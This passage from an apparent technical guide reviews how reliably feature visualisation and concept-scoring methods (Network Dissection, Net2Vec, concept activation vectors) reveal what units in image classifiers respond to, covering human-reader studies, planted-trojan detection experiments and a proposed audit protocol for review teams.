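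Some difference in the early layers would be acceptable, because a generated image may have unusual colours and edges and still show the right object. But the low scores extended into layers that researchers associate with parts of objects, where a good generated image of a cat should resemble a real one. The rise at the end is only weak evidence for the method. The program changed the image until the last layer gave a high score for "cat", so the activations just before that layer had to become more cat-like, however the earlier layers responded.

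One possible explanation is that generated images are unfamiliar to the network. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with two further collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but networks are typically 10 to 15 per cent less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. If unfamiliarity were enough to explain the difference, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object should also produce very different activations. Instead, their activations were much more similar than those of a generated image and an ordinary photograph of its class, except in the last few layers. Either unfamiliarity is not the cause, or generated images are much less familiar to the network than anything in NINCO.

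The score may be low partly because the check compares activations one position at a time, so an ear in the top left corner does not match an ear in the centre. Photographs tend to have their subject near the middle, whereas generated images often repeat a pattern across the whole frame. A team could find out how much this matters by averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlations.

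An image that passes the check may also still be a poor explanation. Geirhos and colleagues use the example of cows that always stand on grass. If a unit responds only to grass but its generated image shows a realistic cow on grass, the network will process this image much like a real photograph. The image will pass, but an engineer may still label the unit a cow detector. The check therefore helps little with spurious concepts that always accompany valid ones, such as rulers beside suspicious moles.

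### What the highest point of a function reveals

A better method might pass the check, but Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on any method based on maximising activation. They treated a unit as a function that takes an image and returns an activation between 0 and 1. At best, activation maximisation finds the image with the highest activation and, run in reverse, the image with the lowest. They asked whether someone who knows these two images and their activations can predict the unit's activation for a new image.

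Two functions of a single number *x* between 0 and 1 show the difficulty:

*f*(*x*) = *x*

*g*(*x*) = max(0, 10*x* − 9)

The functions *f* and *g* both have a minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and a maximum of 1 at *x* = 1, so a visualisation could return the same result for both. At *x* = 0.8, however, *f* gives 0.8 and *g* gives 0. Anyone who has seen only the visualisation must make the same prediction for both. The safest guess is 0.4, which is wrong by 0.4 in either case, and any other guess is further off for one of them.

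Each function is an ordinary neuron with a ReLU, *f* with a weight of 1 and no bias, and *g* with a weight of 10 and a bias of −9. Suppose that *x* measures how clearly a ruler is visible in a photograph. Then *f* responds to faint rulers as well as clear ones, while *g* responds only to the clearest, but the images generated for both would show a perfect ruler.

Other pairs of functions are even harder to tell apart. The function max(0, 2*x* − 1) stays at 0 until the midpoint and then rises to 1. The function min(1, 2*x*) rises to 1 by the midpoint and stays there. At *x* = 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so every guess is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Someone who had seen no visualisation could do as well by always guessing 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for any unit and any way of interpreting the images, there is another unit with the same visualisation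 for which the prediction is no better than always guessing the middle of the range.

### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

An engineer usually knows something about a unit, for example that it belongs to a neural network. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for increasingly narrow classes of functions. For each class, they asked whether the visualisation lets someone predict the exact activation, predict it within a chosen margin, or at least tell whether it is closer to the maximum or minimum.

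| What the engineer knows about the unit | Is a prediction guaranteed? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No |
| Training minimised the network's error on some data | No |
| Its activation cannot change faster than a known rate | Only whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum, and only if the rate is low |
| It is made up of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No |
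| It never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises (monotonic) | No |
| It is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes, exactly |
| It is constant | Yes, exactly |

The functions *f* and *g* explain several of these rows because both are piecewise-linear neural networks that are monotonic and convex. Knowing that the unit comes from a trained network does not help either, because each of two rival functions is the best fit for some set of training data.

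A limit on the rate of change (the Lipschitz constant) is more useful. If an engineer knows that the activation can rise by at most 1 when *x* rises by 1, only *f* is possible. If the limit is 1.2, the activation at *x* = 0.8 must lie between 0.76 and 0.96. With a limit of 2, both functions in the second pair are possible again, and the engineer can learn nothing about the midpoint from the visualisation. Adversarial examples suggest that ordinary image networks probably have very high limits.

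A two-pixel image illustrates the row for weighted sums of several inputs. Its pixels, *x* and *y*, each have a value between 0 and 1. One unit computes *x* and another computes 1 − *y*. Both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. When both pixels are white, the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0. The visualisation shows a white pixel beside a black one, but each unit responds to only one of them. Similarly, when a generated image shows a mole and a ruler, an engineer can't tell from the image alone whether the unit responds to the mole, the ruler or both.

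The program can remove this ambiguity by limiting the length of the whole image instead of the range of each pixel. The best image for a weighted sum is then proportional to the weights, as in the earlier example of the unit that computes 3*x* + 4*y*, so a pixel with zero weight stays at zero. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such a constraint could make predictions reliable for weighted sums. It does not do so for units in deep layers, which are not weighted sums of the pixels.

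### How far the theorems apply to trained networks

The theorems cover only the worst case, so they show that misleading units can exist but not how common they are in networks trained in practice. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their examples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but concede that training may make a network more or less likely to learn them, depending on the data. Settling the question would require a theory of which functions training tends to produce, and no such theory exists yet.

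Some evidence suggests that typical units are easier to predict than the worst case. People shown generated images can tell better than chance which of two photographs excites a unit more, although *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) found that they do better with real images. This is consistent with the theorems, which don't rule out correct guesses for some units. The task was easier than predicting the activation for an arbitrary image, since one of the two photographs excited the unit very strongly and the other hardly at all. The engineer also has no way to know in advance whether a particular unit is predictable.

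Geirhos and colleagues tested whether simpler units are easier to interpret, as their theory suggests. They measured simplicity by how straight the path of the optimisation was for 84 units in Inception-V1. They started from photographs that excite each unit, ran the optimisation for 512 steps and recorded how sharply the gradient turned between steps. People who had tried to interpret the same units in an earlier experiment had done better on those whose gradient turned less at the beginning (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure, the distance of the path from a straight line, showed no relationship with their success (0.02). The finding is too weak for an auditor to use as a filter, but it suggests that engineers might make networks easier to visualise by training them to be more linear.

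The empirical check is also narrow, because it covered only one network, one method, ten classes and the units in the last layer. Audits often depend on units in the middle of a network, which have no class labels for grouping photographs. A team could instead treat the photographs that most strongly activate such a unit as its class, and run the comparison on the layers before it.

### Later methods and the same check

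*Feature Accentuation* is a later method whose developers ran a version of the check themselves. Instead of starting from random pixels, the program starts from a photograph *x*₀ and exaggerates whatever excites the unit. It maximises

*a*(*x*) − *λ* · ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*₀)‖

where *a* is the unit's activation and *h* stands for all the activations in an early layer. The second term keeps the new image close to the photograph as the early layer represents it.

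*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports a test on Inception-V1 with 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes. Images made by the conventional method again had low correlations with photographs of their class in most layers. But the accentuated photographs, on average, resembled the other photographs of their class more closely than those photographs resembled one another. The comparison excluded the photograph each image was made from, because that match would have been trivially close.

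Part of this success comes from the design, because the program starts with a real photograph of the class and the penalty holds its early activations in place. Without the penalty, the images drifted back towards the conventional ones. With a very strong penalty, they matched well in the early layers but less well in the late ones. The high scores show that the network processes these images much as it does photographs, but not that everything in them matters to the unit. For example, when the program exaggerated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, it produced bus features, although the iguana had strongly inhibited that class. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends adding an attribution map to show which parts of the original photograph excited the unit. Like MACO's fixed magnitudes, the penalty may also keep a spurious feature from appearing.

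VITAL tries to close the same gap by matching a generated image's activations to those of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues evaluated it mainly with recognition scores and tests on people, rather than with a layer-by-layer comparison. They did examine the second-to-last layer of ResNet50 for five dog breeds, plotting the images in two dimensions so that those with similar activations lay close together. The photographs formed five groups. VITAL's images fell in the middle of the right groups, while the Fourier method's images all fell on a single point away from the groups. DeepInversion's images also landed in the right groups even though people would have trouble recognising a dog in them, so an image can evidently have typical activations without being recognisable to people.

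A fair check of VITAL would have to use layers that VITAL did not match, because high similarity in the matched layers would only show that the optimisation had worked. This seems feasible, since Görgün and colleagues found that matching just the first and last blocks of ResNet50 gave good images. A team could match those two blocks and run the check on the blocks in between, averaging each channel over all positions.

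### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it. In exploration, a team uses the generated image to decide what to test. If the image for a unit in a skin-lesion network contains evenly spaced marks, the team has reason to collect photographs with and without rulers and compare the unit's activations. If the image was misleading, the team has lost only a few hours. The discovery of noodles among the features for "wok" was exploration of this kind, because it was followed by a test on an altered photograph.

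A team that relies on the generated image alone for confirmation might see a ragged border in it and record that the unit responds to ragged borders, as the specification requires. This could be a serious mistake, because the unit may behave like *g* and respond only to extremely ragged borders. Rulers may also activate it to 80 per cent of its maximum, which an image of the maximum would not reveal. The absence of a forbidden concept from the image is therefore particularly weak evidence that the unit does not respond to it.

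Confirming a hypothesis about a unit requires measuring its activation on photographs, preferably ones not used to form the hypothesis. For the ruler unit, the team could take 100 photographs of lesions and add the same ruler to each at ten levels of visibility, from barely perceptible to fully opaque. If the average activation rises steadily, the unit resembles *f*, and if it jumps near full opacity, the unit resembles *g*. In either case, the team would learn more about the unit's response to faint rulers than it could from any image of the maximum.

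Geirhos and colleagues also advise engineers to look at dataset examples alongside generated images, and ask researchers who propose a new method to run the check on it. Dataset examples pass the check automatically because they are real photographs, but the theoretical limit still applies to them, since two units can share the ten photographs that activate them most strongly and respond quite differently to an eleventh. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that selecting examples with a fixed cut-off can be unstable, because a small change in the cut-off may replace many of the examples and appear to change the unit's meaning.

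### Audits of other people's models

All of this assumes that nobody has tried to mislead the engineer. A supplier who controls a model can make its visualisations misleading while leaving its behaviour on ordinary photographs almost unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that this happens often, but a supplier can have a motive when part of a network's accuracy depends on a forbidden concept, because hiding the concept is easier than removing it.

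They conclude that feature visualisation is not a reliable tool for an auditor who did not train the model, such as a regulator, although earlier authors had proposed it for such audits. Adding dataset examples does not solve the problem, because a supplier can manipulate those too.

An outside auditor can still use the pictures as leads. A unit that appears to respond to rulers deserves investigation whoever supplied the network, and tests on photographs will show whether the suspicion is justified. But a complete set of harmless pictures should not affect the auditor's decision. The auditor should rely on tests with photographs that the supplier has not seen, or supervise the training and keep a verified copy of the resulting network. A hospital that trains its own network has to allow for misleading units but not for deliberate deception.

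## Checking that people read the images correctly

A reviewer can misread an image even if it represents the unit faithfully. They may mistake thin dark lines for ruler markings when the unit responds to hairs. Researchers have tested how well people read these images by asking them to predict how a unit responds to new photographs, and by planting a fault in a network to see whether they find it.

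### Choosing the photograph that excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues reported the first such test on units inside a network, Inception-V1, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that excite a unit strongly and nine that excite it least. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and had to pick the one that excites it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were either photographs or images generated with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

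The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly in 92 per cent of trials with photographs and 82 per cent with generated images. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to 50 per cent. They were also more confident with photographs than with generated images, and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. Units that looked especially clear were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

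A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images:

| Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with generated images |
|---|---|---|
| One that excites the unit strongly | 73% | 64% |
| Nine that excite it strongly and nine that excite it least | 91% | 72% |

A reviewer should therefore see several images per unit, including some that leave it inactive. In the experiment, people who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who did not. An audit may still need a dermatologist, because nobody in the experiment had to give a pattern its medical name.

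A participant may also choose correctly without being able to name the feature. When Borowski and colleagues looked at the difficult units, they were often surprised that anyone had found the right photograph.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

This task cannot show whether a reader knows if a unit responds to the cow or to the grass, because a photograph of a cow usually contains both. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses a task that can. The experimenters took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch over part of it. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy excites the unit more. If generated images isolate the cause of a response,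 as *Feature Visualization* suggests, they should help participants more than photographs do.

Generated images did not help people noticeably more than photographs did. The 250 crowdworkers in the analysis were split into five groups of 50. Those who saw generated images were right in 67 per cent of trials. The groups that saw photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the decisive spot were right in 66 to 67 per cent. People who saw no reference images were still right in 60 per cent, probably because they could guess that a patch over the main object matters more than a patch over the sky. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered would give the right answer in 63 per cent of trials. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers.

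The later studies by Görgün and colleagues and by Fel and colleagues used the same kind of task but got very different results for the Fourier method, so the choice of units and photographs evidently matters a lot. Zimmermann and colleagues also found large differences between units. People found one that responded to a yellow and black pattern easy, but they did little better than chance on many others.

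They measured how far participants agreed with one another by using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The highest average was 0.40. If two people each choose the left copy half the time, they agree by chance in 50 per cent of trials, so a kappa of 0.40 means they agree in 70 per cent. People who saw generated images were relatively inconsistent with one another, which matters for an audit that depends on one person's reading.

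### Other networks and less extreme photographs

Both studies used a network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks, including newer convolutional networks and vision transformers. They tested 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. Of these responses, 76,000 passed their quality checks.

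With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent for every network. They scored slightly lower for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, and for the vision transformers than for GoogLeNet, although GoogLeNet classifies images less accurately. The researchers made no generated images for the vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method for doing so. For the other networks, generated images helped less than photographs. They helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, but still far less than photographs.

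The scores depended heavily on the choice of test photographs. The earlier tests used photographs from the very top and bottom of each unit's activation range. For two versions of ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues instead used photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation and similarly less extreme ones from the bottom. Scores fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to 50 per cent when they were generated images. Units that were easy with the extreme photographs were not reliably easy with the less extreme ones.

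This fits the proof by Geirhos and colleagues that knowing how a unit responds at the extremes of its range need not tell us how it responds in between. A reviewer who can recognise the clearest ruler images may have little idea how the unit responds to an ordinary photograph of a mole.

### Passing the test by elimination

Even the 80 per cent may overstate how well people read the images. For example, if the images that least activate a unit all show corn, and one of the two test photographs also shows corn, a participant can choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

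Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They replaced the strongly exciting reference images with ones from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the unit, so participants should have scored 50 per cent. The 62 people tested on ResNet-50 scored 60.0 per cent over 2,480 trials, and the 46 tested on the transformer ViT-B/32 scored 53.6 per cent over 1,840 trials.

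The two networks' baselines differ enough to reverse their ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50's score is about 23 percentage points above its baseline and ViT-B/32's is about 26 above its own, so by this measure the transformer is easier to read.

The objection does not apply to all the earlier results. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants who saw only one strongly exciting image could not answer by elimination, because they had no weakly exciting images to compare. They still scored 73 per cent with a photograph and 64 per cent with a generated image. Elimination is also impossible in the task with the covered photographs, because both copies show the same scene.

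### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks in which participants cannot reach the answer by eliminating a wrong one. In both tasks, the participant sees a MACO image of the feature, nine photographs that activate it and, for each photograph, a heat map of where the feature is active.

In the first task, the participant clicks on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. The score depends on the heat map of that photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and *p*₀ the share of pixels with a value below the map's average. Then the score is

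0.5 · *p* / *p*₀ if the clicked pixel is below average, and

0.5 + 0.5 · (*p* − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀) otherwise.

Suppose that 80 per cent of the pixels are below average because the feature is active in one small area. A click on a pixel that exceeds 90 per cent of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.1/0.2 = 0.75, and a click on one that exceeds 40 per cent scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5, the score for a pixel of average value, as chance. But someone who clicked at random on this map would average only 0.35, so the scale is somewhat strict for features that are active in a small area.

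In the second task, the participant describes the feature in a short sentence and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. A vision-language model measures how well the description fits crops from the nine photographs, and a language model measures how similar the participants' descriptions are to each other.

The main study covered six vision transformers and no convolutional networks, and its features came from sparse autoencoders rather than single channels. It analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, where their confidence averaged 3.68. Yet DINOv2 came last for pointing and for agreement between descriptions, and second to last for how well the descriptions fitted. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between confidence and the quality of the descriptions was only 0.30 to 0.34.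 Six networks are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a reviewer's confidence is not a good enough reason to accept a label.

Networks whose features were active in small areas were easier to read (rank correlation 0.91 with the pointing score). This may not help an auditor pick out readable units within one network, because Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) looked for such a relationship among individual units and did not find a reliable one.

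### Computed substitutes for human readers

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 human responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. They published their data partly so that others could develop automatic measures. According to Colin and colleagues, a follow-up in 2024 replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar the images look, and its scores correlated with the human ones.

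Dreyer and colleagues built a measure called clarity into SemanticLens. It compares the lists of numbers *v* that the vision-language model produces for a unit's *m* dataset examples, and averages the similarity over all pairs:

clarity = 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) · Σ cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

The cosine is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. With three examples whose similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the clarity is 0.8. A second measure is used to find polysemantic units. It divides the examples into two groups, adds up the lists in each group, and subtracts the similarity between the two sums from 1. If half the examples show foxes and half show cars, the result is high.

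Dreyer and colleagues compared their measures with the judgements of more than 218 crowdworkers and found correlations above 0.74. The measures were often better than the crowdworkers at spotting the odd one out among three concepts, although crowdworkers have an incentive to hurry.

Clarity is useful for sorting hundreds of units, but it measures only whether the vision-language model represents the examples similarly. If every example shows a mole with a ruler beside it, clarity will be high, but the reviewer still can't tell which of the two the unit responds to. High clarity also doesn't show that the reviewer will choose the right word. SemanticLens has separate scores for how well a unit matches a required concept.

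### Finding a fault that someone has planted

An audit also has to find faults, which is a different skill from predicting activations. Nobody knows how many faults a reviewer has missed in a real network, so Casper, Li and colleagues planted twelve faults in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, 2023). Planted faults like these are called trojans, and the feature that sets one off is its trigger.

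The trojans were of three types, with four of each. A patch trojan responds to a small picture pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face that makes the network answer "bullfrog". A style trojan responds to an overall look, such as a jaguar-skin texture. A natural-feature trojan responds to an ordinary object, such as a fork that makes the network answer "cicada". To plant them, Casper and colleagues altered or relabelled a few training images, 1 in 3,000 for each patch or style and about 1 in 1,500 for each natural feature, and trained the network a little longer. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points. The patch and style trojans worked in 82 to 100 per cent of test images, and the natural-feature trojans in 31 to 43 per cent.

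For each trojan, nine methods generated or selected images that might reveal the trigger. Participants saw ten images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. A thousand people took part, 100 for each method and 100 who saw the images from all nine.

| Method | How well people identified the triggers |
|---|---|
| TABOR, a method designed to reconstruct trojans | Among the worst |
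| Fourier method, class score | Among the worst |
| Fourier method, hidden units | Among the worst |
| Images drawn by a small network (CPPN), hidden units | In between |
| Images drawn by a small network (CPPN), class score | Among the best |
| Adversarial patches, optimised pixel by pixel | In between |
| Adversarial patches drawn by an image generator (two versions) | Among the best |
| SNAFUE, which selects real image patches that fool the network | Among the best |
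| All nine together | Best overall, but not by a significant margin |

The best single method reached 49 per cent. No method helped people find the style trojans. Pictures of hidden units were less useful than pictures of the class score, even though Casper and colleagues selected the ten units that raised the score most. They suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through several units together, and that each unit also shows features unrelated to it. An audit of units one by one could miss a fault for the same reason.

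When CLIP took the place of the participants, it identified fewer triggers than people did. In a separate test, most of the 16 attribution methods barely outperformed an edge detector at locating the trigger, even though they had access to images containing it.

### The 2024 competition

The same network contained four more trojans whose triggers were kept secret. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) invited other researchers to find them by any means, and to improve on the 49 per cent for the twelve known trojans. A team led by Yun set a new record on the known trojans. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

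| Entry | Approach | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Selects real image patches that fool the network | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Activation maximisation with weak constraints | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Generates a patch, describes it in words and refines it with a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Ranks concept names by their effect on the class score | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains an image generator to draw patches that fool the network | 4 of 4 |

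Prototype Generation is the closest to ordinary feature visualisation. Maximising the class score tended to hide the trigger behind the normal features of the class. Changing the objective reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. An image generated for "malignant" could hide a ruler in the same way.

Both entries that found all four triggers compared the altered network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for instance, looked for concepts that affected the class score in the altered network but not in an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. A hospital that buys a skin-lesion classifier rarely has a clean version to compare it with.

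The competition does show that such faults can be found. Casper and colleagues note that, across the two studies, several methods helped people identify all the patch and natural-feature trojans, though not the style trojans. But unlike a reviewer in a real audit, the researchers knew that a fault existed and which class it affected, and the survey participants chose from eight options that included the right answer.

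### Faults that the reviewer does not expect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues examined how much it matters whether the reviewer knows what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if it then assigned more than 85 per cent of these images to the class trained with the signal, and as normal if the figure was below 10 per cent for every signal and class.

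They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only one of the two groups of participants knew about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: an attribution map, a measure of how strongly named concepts affect a class, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction.

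None of the explanations helped the group without prior knowledge detect the fault. In the group with prior knowledge, only the concept measure helped, and only for visible signals. In a separate analysis, attribution maps sometimes made a normal network appear to rely on a signal when it did not.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test feature visualisation, which might do better because it does not need an image that contains the signal. Their results still suggest that a list of suspected concepts makes a large difference. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the signal is unknown and concludes, more optimistically, that some of them may be effective.

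### A protocol for a review team

No study has tested a complete review procedure, but the results suggest what one should contain. The numbers below are for illustration.

1. *Prepare the pictures.* For each influential unit, one person collects nine photographs that excite it most, nine that excite it least, some from the middle of its range, and a few generated images. This person removes the unit's number, its measured influence and any existing label, and mixes in some decoys, which are sets of random photographs with nothing in common.
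2. *Label blind.* Three readers work separately, and at least one of them knows the subject, such as a dermatologist. Each describes what they think excites the unit and what similar thing should not, or writes "no common pattern". They have not yet seen the lists of valid and spurious concepts.
3. *Match the labels to the lists.* The readers now receive the lists and decide which concept, if any, each unit represents. They look at all the pictures again for the spurious concepts, because people find expected faults more easily. The team keeps both sets of answers.
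4. *Measure agreement.* The team calculates kappa for each pair of readers before they discuss their answers.
5. *Predict new responses.* Each reader sees 50 pairs of photographs that played no part in the labelling, and says which of each pair excites the unit more. The pairs come from the whole range of activations. Some are copies of one photograph with different parts covered.
6. *Look for planted faults.* The readers also review networks in which a colleague has planted faults, mixed with clean ones, without knowing which is which.

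Kappa is necessary in step 4 because spurious units are rare, so two readers would agree on most units by chance. Suppose each reader marks 10 of 100 units as spurious, and 6 of these are the same. They agree on 92 units, but by chance alone they would agree on 82, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. The eight units on which they disagree need a third opinion and a test on photographs. If readers often find a pattern in the decoys, the team should also distrust their labels for the real units.

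For step 5, a reader who guesses will get 25 of 50 pairs right on average and has about a 3 per cent chance of getting 32 or more. The true baseline may be higher, as Colin and colleagues showed. The team can measure it by giving other people the same pairs with uninformative reference images. If they score 60 per cent, a reader needs 37 correct answers rather than 32. With 40 units and three readers, the step takes 6,000 judgements, or 7 to 15 hours in total at the four to nine seconds per answer that Zimmermann and colleagues recorded.

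A reader who fails step 5 has not understood the unit, however confident they are, and the unit belongs with those that match neither list. Passing shows only that the reader can predict the unit's response to this kind of photograph.

In step 6, the team can plant faults as Adebayo and colleagues did, for example by adding a ruler to the training images of malignant lesions and checking that the network then relies on it. Some of the planted faults should be subtle, such as a colour cast or a blurred background, because style faults were the hardest type to detect. Even if the readers find all ten of ten planted faults, their true detection rate could be as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Their rate for real faults may be lower still because, as Casper and colleagues point out, networks tend to learn planted faults particularly strongly.

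## Scoring how well a unit matches a required concept

A label such as "ruler" is a reader's impression, but the plan for the pedestrian detector required a measured overlap of at least 0.3 between a unit's response and the labelled legs. Older scoring methods compare a unit's activations with labels that people have supplied. Newer ones use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which places images and texts in one space, so nobody has to label the images. They take much less work, but any mistakes the model makes carry over into the audit.

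### Overlap with a labelled area

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each channel as if its task were to colour in one concept. They compared it with Broden, an image collection that they assembled from several others. Broden has labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and most of the labels mark the exact pixels. The procedure has five steps:

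1. Run every image through the network and record the channel's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the channel's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
5. Compare the marked area with the labelled area for each concept.

The last step uses *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one. Suppose a unit marks 60 pixels of a photograph, a ruler covers 50, and 30 pixels belong to both. The union has 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 pixels, so the IoU is 30/80 = 0.375.

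Bau and colleagues added up the pixels over all images before dividing. If a second photograph contains a ruler of 20 pixels and the unit stays below its threshold, the score over both images becomes 30/100 = 0.30.

"Network Dissection" counts a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and labels it with the highest-scoring concept if several qualify. This cut-off is lenient: a unit that marks 52 pixels reaches 0.04 if only 4 of them lie on a ruler that also covers 52 pixels. The paper used it to compare whole networks, and other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. An audit that must establish what a single unit detects needs a stricter cut-off.

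However, the method keeps scores low, because a unit can mark only about 0.5 per cent of the total area. If a concept covers 5 per cent, even a unit whose marked pixels all lie on the concept scores only 0.5/5 = 0.1. A unit that marked pixels at random would score about 0.0046, so a score of 0.04 is nearly nine times better than chance. No unit could reach the threshold of 0.3 for legs if legs covered more than about 1.7 per cent of the area. A team therefore has to fix the share of marked pixels before it sets a threshold for the overlap.

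Bau and colleagues also asked crowdworkers whether the labels described the image patches that most strongly activate each unit, using only AlexNet units for which people had already agreed on a description. The crowdworkers accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71 per cent in the fifth, compared with 82 and 91 per cent of human-written labels. One reason for the gap is that Broden has too few colours and textures to describe the early layers. A unit cannot score well if its concept is missing from the collection, so a dermatology team would have to outline rulers and ragged borders itself.

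### Combinations of channels

To score concepts that a network represents with several channels together, Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, gave each channel a weight *w* and learned the weights from Broden's labelled images. For each position in the image they computed

*M* = σ(Σ *w*ₖ · [*A*ₖ > *T*ₖ])

The bracket is 1 if the activation *A*ₖ of channel *k* exceeds its threshold *T*ₖ, and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and a result above 0.5 means the concept is present at that position. Suppose the weights for "leg" are 2 for a trouser channel, 1.5 for a shoe channel and −4 for a street-light channel. Where only the trouser and shoe channels are active, the sum is 3.5 and *M* is 0.97. If the street-light channel is also active, the sum is −0.5 and *M* falls to 0.38.

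In AlexNet, the combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 92 per cent of concepts in the first layer and 76 per cent in the fifth. In the fifth layer, performance peaked at about 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. The combination did worse mostly when a concept had fewer than a hundred training images or covered less than 1 per cent of the picture, which could easily apply to a ruler.

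Fong and Vedaldi also found that a single channel often stayed below its threshold in images that contained its concept. In many photographs of dogs, the channel's overlap with the dog was zero. A total over all images hides these failures. Many channels also served several concepts. One seemed to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Switching off such a channel to test one concept will disturb the others too.

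### A direction from example images

Outlining a concept in thousands of images is slow work. A *concept activation vector*, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires only one set of images that contain the concept and another set that do not. The team records the activations *z* of a layer for both sets and trains a linear classifier, or probe, to separate them:

*v* · *z* + *b* > 0 if the concept is present

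The list of weights *v* is the concept activation vector, and *b* is a constant. A simpler way to calculate *v* is to subtract the average activations for photographs without the concept from the averages for photographs with it. If two channels average 5 and 2 for photographs with rulers, and 1 and 2 for photographs without, the vector is (4, 0), so only the first channel helps to tell the two sets apart. The team can then visualise *v* like any other direction in the layer.

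Researchers commonly judge the vector by how accurately the probe classifies new images. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed that this can be misleading. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a layer of ResNet50, each with 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. For each object, they then collected 50 images in which the probe had wrongly detected it. They trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from ordinary images without the object, so the second "horse" probe, for example, was trained without any images of horses.

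The second probes still classified 74 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 81 per cent for the originals. The cosine similarity between the two vectors averaged 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the false alarms may have shared real features with the object, as a cow shares legs and fur with a horse. But the next test suggests that much of the accuracy came from the surroundings.

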